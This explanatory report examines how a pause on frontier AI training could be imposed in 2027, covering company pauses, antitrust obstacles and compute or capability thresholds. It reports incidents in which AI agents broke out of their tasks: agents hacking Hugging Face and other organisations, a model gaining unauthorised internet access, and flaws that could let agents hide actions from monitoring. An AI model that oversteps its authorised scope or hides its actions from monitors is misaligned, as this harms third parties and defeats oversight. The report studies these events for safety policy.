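# A pause on frontier AI development in 2027: how it could be imposed and how likely it is

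## What counts as a pause

A pause on frontier AI development is a halt to the training of AI models above a stated level, for a set period or until a stated condition is met. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. Few companies can train one, and the debate focuses most on OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. Proposed pauses range from a few weeks at a single company to ten years under an agreement between the United States and China. Writers also use "pause" loosely for decisions that don't stop any training, such as withholding a finished model from the public. The likelihood of a pause in 2027 depends heavily on which of these is meant.

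### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a vast collection of adjustable numbers that are set during training. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict data such as text. The model predicts how a passage continues, and the training software compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. Repeating this over an enormous body of text gives the model its general abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), pretraining takes more time and money than any other stage.

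Reinforcement learning (RL) training comes later. Developers set the model tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Running the model once its weights are fixed is called inference. This includes answering a user's question and the work of an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer by itself.

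Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). They calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each chip performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train its GPT-6 Astra model. If each chip averaged 10^15 operations per second (a round number for illustration), 100,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in five months. Fithian argues that a developer could hardly do this while pretending to use the chips for something else, which makes large training runs practical to stop.

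Developers also use finished models to help build the next ones. This can create a loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) defines the term more strictly, as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. That has not happened yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that current models cannot create their successors without human involvement, though they may be able to soon. Even with people involved, AI already speeds up development substantially. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cites a November study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

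A halt to training leaves inference running, so developers can still use existing models to work out better training methods. The first training run after the halt may then start from a stronger position than the postponed run would have.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known request for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute published it on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Under its proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments would impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

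"Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed that labs and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would meanwhile set up regulators for AI, track large pools of computing power, fund safety research and make developers liable for harm. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of compute. The letter argued that this point had already come.

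Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the text, also signed. The total later passed 30,000. Some early signatures were fake, because the letter spread on social media before its planned publication and pranksters added the names of people who had never seen it.

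Two days after the *Fortune* report, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute said it did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. It answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that training compute was a good proxy and that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of it. It cited as a precedent the halt biologists placed on recombinant DNA experiments before their 1975 conference at Asilomar, where they agreed on rules for resuming. It also thought six months was too short for anyone else to catch up with the leading labs.

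The weakest part of the request was that it included no test for deciding when training could start again. The institute had named a minimum length and a list of things to do, but it conceded in the FAQ that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The biologists at Asilomar handled this better, ending their halt by agreeing which experiments could go ahead and under what rules.

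No lab paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was accurate, a six-month pause might have changed little for OpenAI, which announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Among other critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted an indefinite halt, while the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others thought the letter drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not call for a pause. The campaign group PauseAI started in the Netherlands the same month.

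In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the request "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that there is plenty to study, because current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This gives a pause the purpose that the letter left unclear, but it doesn't address the letter's other gap, which is how to tell whether the pause had worked.

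### Six features and four kinds

Six features define a pause: whom it binds, which activity it stops, the threshold above which it applies, how long it lasts, what starts it and what ends it. The 2023 request clearly applied to every lab and covered training, but it defined the threshold vaguely and gave no condition for ending the pause.

The effect of a pause depends on which activity it stops. A developer that stops pretraining delays its next generation of models but can keep improving the current generation with RL training. If it stops only RL training, the next generation can stay on schedule. The threshold is the measured level of compute or capability above which the restriction applies. A developer can calculate a run's compute before it begins, but can't be certain of a model's capabilities until there is a model to test.

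A halt in AI development counts as a pause when a developer or a government orders it for safety, security or some other public purpose. A training run that stops because hardware fails or chips arrive late does not count. The exit condition, which must be met before the pause ends, can be as simple as a date. It can also be a safety standard, in which case it matters a great deal who judges whether the developer has met it.

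Four kinds of pause follow from the question of who imposes the halt:

- A company pause is one that a single developer imposes on itself.
- A coordinated pause is one that several developers agree to observe without a law requiring it. The 2023 letter asked for this, with government action as the fallback.
- A national pause is one that a government imposes, by statute or order, on the developers under its jurisdiction.
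- An international pause is one that two or more states, including the United States and China, agree to impose.

The lines between company, national and international pauses are fairly clear. If three companies stop in the same month without an agreement, that counts as three company pauses. If the United States stops its own developers in the hope that China will follow, the pause is national until China agrees. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that this sequence could lead to a larger pause. He and Fithian are among more than two dozen researchers who in October 2026 proposed a ten-year international pause. Under their plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make chips suited only to inference, so that people could keep using existing models. Both states would have to want the pause, and each would want it only if it could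 check that the other had stopped. A company can pause without such a check, which is partly why companies have paused and states have not.

### Measures that resemble a pause

Pacing means slowing, but not necessarily halting, development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible.

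Amodei rejects the word "pause", but the federal law he wants for frontier AI could produce one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains how the law's last principle would work. Amodei would rather block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. The law would stop nobody if every developer's safeguards kept up, but a developer whose safeguards fell behind would have to stop training above a stated level until it met a condition, which amounts to a national pause.

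Amodei's proposed waiting period is a clearer case of pacing. It is a fixed time during which a new model may not be used to develop its successors. UA.News reports that he compares it to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days as an experiment. The rule restricts only the use of a finished model to develop new ones, with exceptions for safety work. Unlike a pause, it lets training continue throughout, so long as people and older models do the research. But it does address the loop of self-improvement, which a halt to training leaves open.

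Delaying a model's release to customers may not slow development. The developer has already trained the model, can keep training others, and may be using it internally for research.

Unlike a pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) has no exit condition. The best-known call for a prohibition does have exit conditions, though very demanding ones. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The request did not include a threshold that anyone could apply to a particular training run. If a regulator set one, and a planned run would cross it, the prohibition would work as a pause of unknown length.

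A halt to building data centres limits growth in the supply of computing power. It may make future training runs smaller or later, but developers can keep training with the chips they have.

### Hard cases

Anthropic's decision to move a pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 is the hardest case to classify. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, calls it a delay, as Amodei does. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong, calls it a pause and quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better security and better alignment (roughly, making a model reliably do what its developers intend) than it then had. It put off the run by at least six weeks to work on both. No incident had prompted the decision.

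Anthropic's delay counts as a company pause, though a weak one. The run had not started, but the 2023 letter also aimed largely at runs that had not started, and a run does not go ahead whether a developer interrupts it or holds it back for safety. The delay also has the other features of a pause. It binds one developer, applies to pretraining at the scale of its next frontier model, and has an exit condition, because Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The pause is weak because smaller-scale research continues, the company itself judges the exit condition, and outsiders largely have to take its word that the run was due in November.

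Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The Future of Life Institute thought a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up. By Amodei's estimate, a pause of that length would now use up at least half of the American lead if Chinese developers kept working.

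A two-week halt to RL training alone also counts as a company pause if it covers frontier models and the developer orders it for safety or security. RL training counts because it changes what a model can do. OpenAI's stoppage of September 2026 was close to this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. An interruption that short may barely delay the next model. A forecast that counts such halts will give a much higher probability than one that requires three months or more, so the probability of a pause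 is hard to interpret unless the forecast states a minimum length.

A ban on releasing models doesn't count as a pause if training can continue. UNN reports that Anthropic has suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public and postponed the full internal deployment of one. Neither measure stops a training run, though postponing internal deployment does more than an ordinary release delay because it limits what the model can contribute to research.

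A cap on training compute becomes a pause only when it stops a run that a developer had planned. Suppose a statute limited training runs to 10^29 FLOP when the largest planned run was 10^28. Every developer would comply without changing its plans. If planned runs later exceeded the cap and a developer had to shelve one, a pause would begin then, without new legislation.

OpenAI's latest proposal is hard to classify for the same reason. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News reports that the limits would rise as safety methods improved, and that OpenAI would track capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity differently, which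 makes their figures hard to compare. Until somebody sets a numerical limit that applies across companies, nobody can tell whether it would allow the next planned training run.

A pause begins on the day training stops or a scheduled run fails to start, regardless of the date of the announcement or of any law behind it.

| Event in 2027 | Does a pause begin in 2027? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic puts off its January run again | No, this prolongs a pause that began in 2026 | Company |
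| Anthropic starts the run, then stops it over a security problem | Yes | Company |
| A developer halts RL training of its frontier models for two weeks on safety grounds | Yes, a short and partial one | Company |
| Several developers agree to start no run above a set size for three months | Yes, if it holds back a run | Coordinated |
| A developer finishes a model and withholds it from the public | No | None |
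| Congress requires a waiting period of 60 to 90 days | No, this is pacing | None |
| A statute caps compute above every planned run | Only once a developer stops or shelves a run because of it | National |
| A regulator forbids a training run until the developer improves its safeguards | Yes | National |
| Congress passes a halt that takes effect in 2028 | No | National, from 2028 |
| The United States and China both stop frontier training under an agreement | Yes | International |

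### Early December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic's was the only company pause in force. OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models two months earlier. The heads of both companies had published proposals for limits on 30 November. Amodei wanted Congress to write his into law, while UA.News noted that Altman and Brockman had not explained what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. There was no coordinated, national or international pause. Nautilus reported that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Amodei did, however, welcome White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and said calls for new restrictions were growing. In January, Anthropic would either start its training run or extend the delay.

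## Pauses that companies make, alone or together

Anthropic's delay was the fourth company pause since August 2026. OpenAI had stopped some of its training twice, and Anthropic had suspended part of its RL training in the summer.

| Company and month | What prompted the pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in | RL training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned RL run | Two weeks for the release training; the large run restarted on 28 August |
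| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by AI agents that summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January or later |

### The Hugging Face break-in and what followed

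In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could hack, some of the agents strayed from the exercise and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The damage was small. Amodei wrote in September that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have done catastrophic damage, and that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

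Other developers soon reported similar cases. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models.

OpenAI's first pause covered some reinforcement learning (RL) but not pretraining. Axios reported in August that the company had stopped "deployment-focused" RL training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* in September. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a computer network, in which a model attempts tasks and earns scores.

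OpenAI's September pause covered much more. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and this halted much of the internal work done by AI agents. Reports differ on the reason. The Straits Times and The Tribune cite the model's unauthorised internet access. The Insider's Russian report, *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, also mentions agents that had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from American government websites.

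The September pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. The company announced this on 23 October, according to the Straits Times. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had reported new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

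While that pause was in force, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for public release in October. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a withheld release rather than a pause, but it is easy to confuse with the training halt of the same fortnight. News reports mixed up Anthropic's decisions in a similar way. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the company's hold on general releases, which is separate from its decision to delay pretraining.

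Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only one of the four pauses that did not follow an incident. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. The company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving the people who train models probably slows development more than postponing the start date does, because they can't prepare the next run while doing other work.

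These four cases, which occurred within about four months, suggest that company pauses are now fairly common but short. A forecaster would count all four if any safety halt to frontier training qualifies, but none if a pause must last at least three months.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which links the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous its abilities are. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it had such a lead, it would still delay development as needed, until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk or until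 it no longer had that lead.

In a June essay, the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, argued against stopping alone. It said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating any wider process for deciding what to do next, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). If that is right, the old pledge would have applied when stopping alone was riskiest, with dangerous models in development and careless rivals close behind.

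Anthropic replaced the pledge with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Outsiders can learn a lot from these, but neither requires the company to stop a training run.

The new condition about a lead will rarely require a long pause. By Amodei's account, American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have much of a lead to use up. The November delay therefore looks voluntary, and the company could choose differently next time. Amodei also writes in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he says this in half a sentence in brackets and gives no test for when it would apply.

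### Can outsiders check a company's pause?

Anthropic told investors about its pretraining delay before it told the public. On 26 October it filed an S-1, in which a company discloses its finances and risks before selling shares in the United States. A critic at techtrenches.dev found the delay among the filing's risk factors. Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. It warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Five weeks later, when the shares were on the market, Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks long, added alignment as a purpose and presented the delay as a first step towards the law he wants.

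The two accounts are compatible, and the filing makes Amodei's more credible. A false statement in an S-1 carries legal risk, so even the critic believes that Anthropic moved something. But no outsider saw the original schedule. If the engineers would not have been ready until late December anyway, the delay set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, and readers could not tell from the filing or the essay. The critic also points out that nobody outside Anthropic will see the run begin.

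The share price is weak evidence of the cost. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But as techtrenches.dev notes, the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The critic puts more weight on Anthropic's continued product launches, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before it listed its shares. I don't think that matters much, because a delay to pretraining affects the models a company will sell many months later.

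Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

To address the problem of trust, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on 12 September, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent. Evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. He admits that Anthropic's own reports, though they run to hundreds of pages, cannot provide this verification.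 Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

There is a strong case for using evaluators to verify pauses, because the facts in dispute are simple and any well-placed employee would know them. An evaluator could read the training schedule before the company changed it and see whether a run had started. A public statement that no run above a certain size had begun would reveal few trade secrets. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which probably covers the weeks when the company decided on the delay. Their published findings concern how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but people in their position could have confirmed the original date if the company had asked.

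Critics doubt that evaluators will get the access they need. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic and OpenAI are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The contract is the more serious concern because Accenture could lose a lot of income if it displeases the company it checks. Amodei compares evaluators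 to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are government employees with legal powers over the banks.

### Why each company wants the others to stop

A company that pauses alone bears all the losses, while its rivals share any safety benefit. The table shows this problem for two developers, A and B, using illustrative monthly gains, with A's listed first.

| | B pauses | B trains |
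|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A trains** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gains 3 by pausing and 4 by training, because training puts it ahead. If B trains, A gains 1 by pausing and 2 by training. A therefore does better by training whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So they both train and each gain 2, although each would gain 3 if both paused.

An agreement can solve this if each side would catch the other cheating soon enough. Suppose A and B agree to pause for six months, and each will resume training if it discovers that the other has cheated. If both keep the agreement, each gains 3 × 6 = 18. A developer that cheats from the start gains 4 a month until its rival finds out, and 2 a month after that. If the rival finds out after three months, the cheat also gains 4 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 18, so cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for longer than that. If a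 secret lead were worth 8 a month, cheating would be worthwhile if it stayed hidden for more than one month, since 8 × 1 + 2 × 5 is also 18. The more valuable developers think a lead is, the sooner they need to be able to detect cheating.

Some developers may prefer a joint pause to a lead of their own, which would swap their 3 and 4 in the table. The Anthropic Institute wrote in June that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and could prove it. If Anthropic means this, it would have no reason to cheat on a rival that had really stopped, and would need only proof that the rival had. The critic at techtrenches.dev called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. That is a real risk with four or five developers, but it does not show that the offer is insincere.

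### The employees' letter and the September pledges

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It said that AI research might soon be automated, that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Unlike the 2023 letter, it did not ask anyone to stop or slow down yet.

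thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatures at 1,224. An early count found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their staff. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms of the letter, including that it was naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. The payoff table partly answers the second criticism, because each company can stop its own work but not its rivals' work, which was the subject of the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human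 survival, thought the wording much too soft.

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further and asked for a slowdown. He argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly aligned agents could do. His first step was embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time.

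Amodei's rivals replied the same day. *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote that Amodei was right but did not commit xAI to anything. Later that month the White House published a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, and Amodei says it recommended steps similar to his plan for evaluators. In November Anthropic added a 14-day limit on using new models for capabilities research, and OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence.

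None of these pledges commits a company to stop training when another does. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. The pledges may still help with a later pause, because companies that have let evaluators in will find it easier to prove that they have stopped training.

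### The antitrust problem

Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". The main obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, regardless of justification. These include agreements to limit output, because competitors who jointly produce less can usually charge more.

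Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that a coordinated pause is exposed to antitrust law because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The same payoff table would describe two cement makers deciding whether to cut production. Both would gain if they cut it together, and their customers would pay higher prices. During a pause, AI developers could keep selling their existing models without spending money to develop better ones. The American Conservative's charge that pacing would create an AI cartel rests on a similar worry, that the rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers.

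Safety may not be an accepted defence, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

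The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it, and other developers pause related work once notified. They resume after they have studied the danger and met safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because section 1 applies only where there is an agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

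The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that keep developers to a pause are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that they had an agreement. Developers could be sued even if they decided to pause separately. If Anthropic and OpenAI postponed training in the same month, a plaintiff would probably look first at the posts in which their chief executives agreed on the need to slow down.

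### Ways to reduce the legal risk

Companies planning a pause could ask the Justice Department's antitrust division for a business review letter, in which the division would state whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. A favourable letter would remove the most immediate federal threat, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the division could change its mind later.

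General guidance would help more companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into new ones, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. Felstead suggests that the agencies describe when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Such guidance would make prosecution less likely, but courts could still disagree with it.

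A standards body could publish the tests a model should pass and the safeguards it should have, and let each developer decide whether to comply. This is easier to defend under antitrust law than a common stopping date, because a developer with good safeguards could carry on. Working through an association does not by itself give companies antitrust immunity, but the association could keep rivals from seeing each other's plans. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the exchange of competitively sensitive information as a separate antitrust concern, and training schedules are plainly sensitive. An independent evaluator could tell each company only whether the others were complying.

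Only Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk of a joint pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures by their actual effect on competition (the "rule of reason"), and it protects ventures that register from triple damages. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict what the partners research outside the venture, as a pause would. Congress could add an exemption for safety pauses alone, which would apply only if an outside body confirmed the danger and the companies did not discuss prices or customers. Felstead thinks it would be cleaner for Congress to order developers to stop when their models cross set capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. That would be a national pause, and he thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.

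Without such a law, the legally safest way for companies to coordinate a pause in 2027 is for each to act separately. Each would announce its own pause and the condition for ending it, let evaluators confirm that training had stopped, and remain free to resume at any time. That freedom keeps the legal risk low, but it also means the arrangement could collapse as soon as one company resumed training.

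## What would start, measure and end a pause

A company that announces a pause, or a legislature that orders one, has to say which work must stop and when it may resume. Either can set these terms in four main ways.

| Limit on | What someone has to measure | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Anyone with access to the chips or their records | Better methods get more capability from the same compute |
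| Capability | Success at dangerous tasks | The developer, government testers or outside auditors | Scores depend on the test, and arrive late |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text it has not seen | At present, only the developer | It misses RL training and reasoning |
| Early use of a new model (a waiting period) | Days since training ended, and what the model has done since | Evaluators inside the company | Somebody has to decide what counts as safety work |

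### Training compute

Chips and running time give the compute of a run. A developer can also estimate it in advance from the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count.

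Pretraining a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nine times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and just under the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Both laws impose duties such as reporting serious incidents, but neither bans training runs above a certain size. The illustrative figure for GPT-6 Astra, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, is thirteen times the Californian threshold, so a limit meant to halt only the next frontier models would have to be much higher than either threshold.

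Reinforcement learning (RL) could put the example over California's threshold. The model generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, which takes about six more. Doing both for 2 trillion tokens adds 8 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26. SB 53 counts RL training, but a regulator who estimated compute only from the model's size and pretraining data would miss it.

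Training thresholds do not count inference, so throughout a pause a developer can often still get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once.

Compute is still the easiest of the four to apply, because a developer knows the figure before a run starts and large runs are hard to hide. But it measures an input, which limits its usefulness. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that even a cap below the compute developers commonly use would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models.

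### Dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network, which is much closer to what people fear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers abilities that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic sets a much lower threshold of over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In either case, someone has to forecast deaths and damage from a test score, which takes a good deal of judgement.

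Existing thresholds mostly trigger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose one to have protections for "High" cyber capability, and OpenAI released it with those protections. A pause needs a threshold at which training stops, and Amodei would let a regulator set it.

The result can depend heavily on how testers run the test. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts will probably fail if testers allow one attempt, but if they allow 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Better tools and more time to reason can also raise the score. Undoing the model's training to refuse harmful requests can raise it too, and someone who stole the weights would probably try that. A threshold therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed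 as well as the score.

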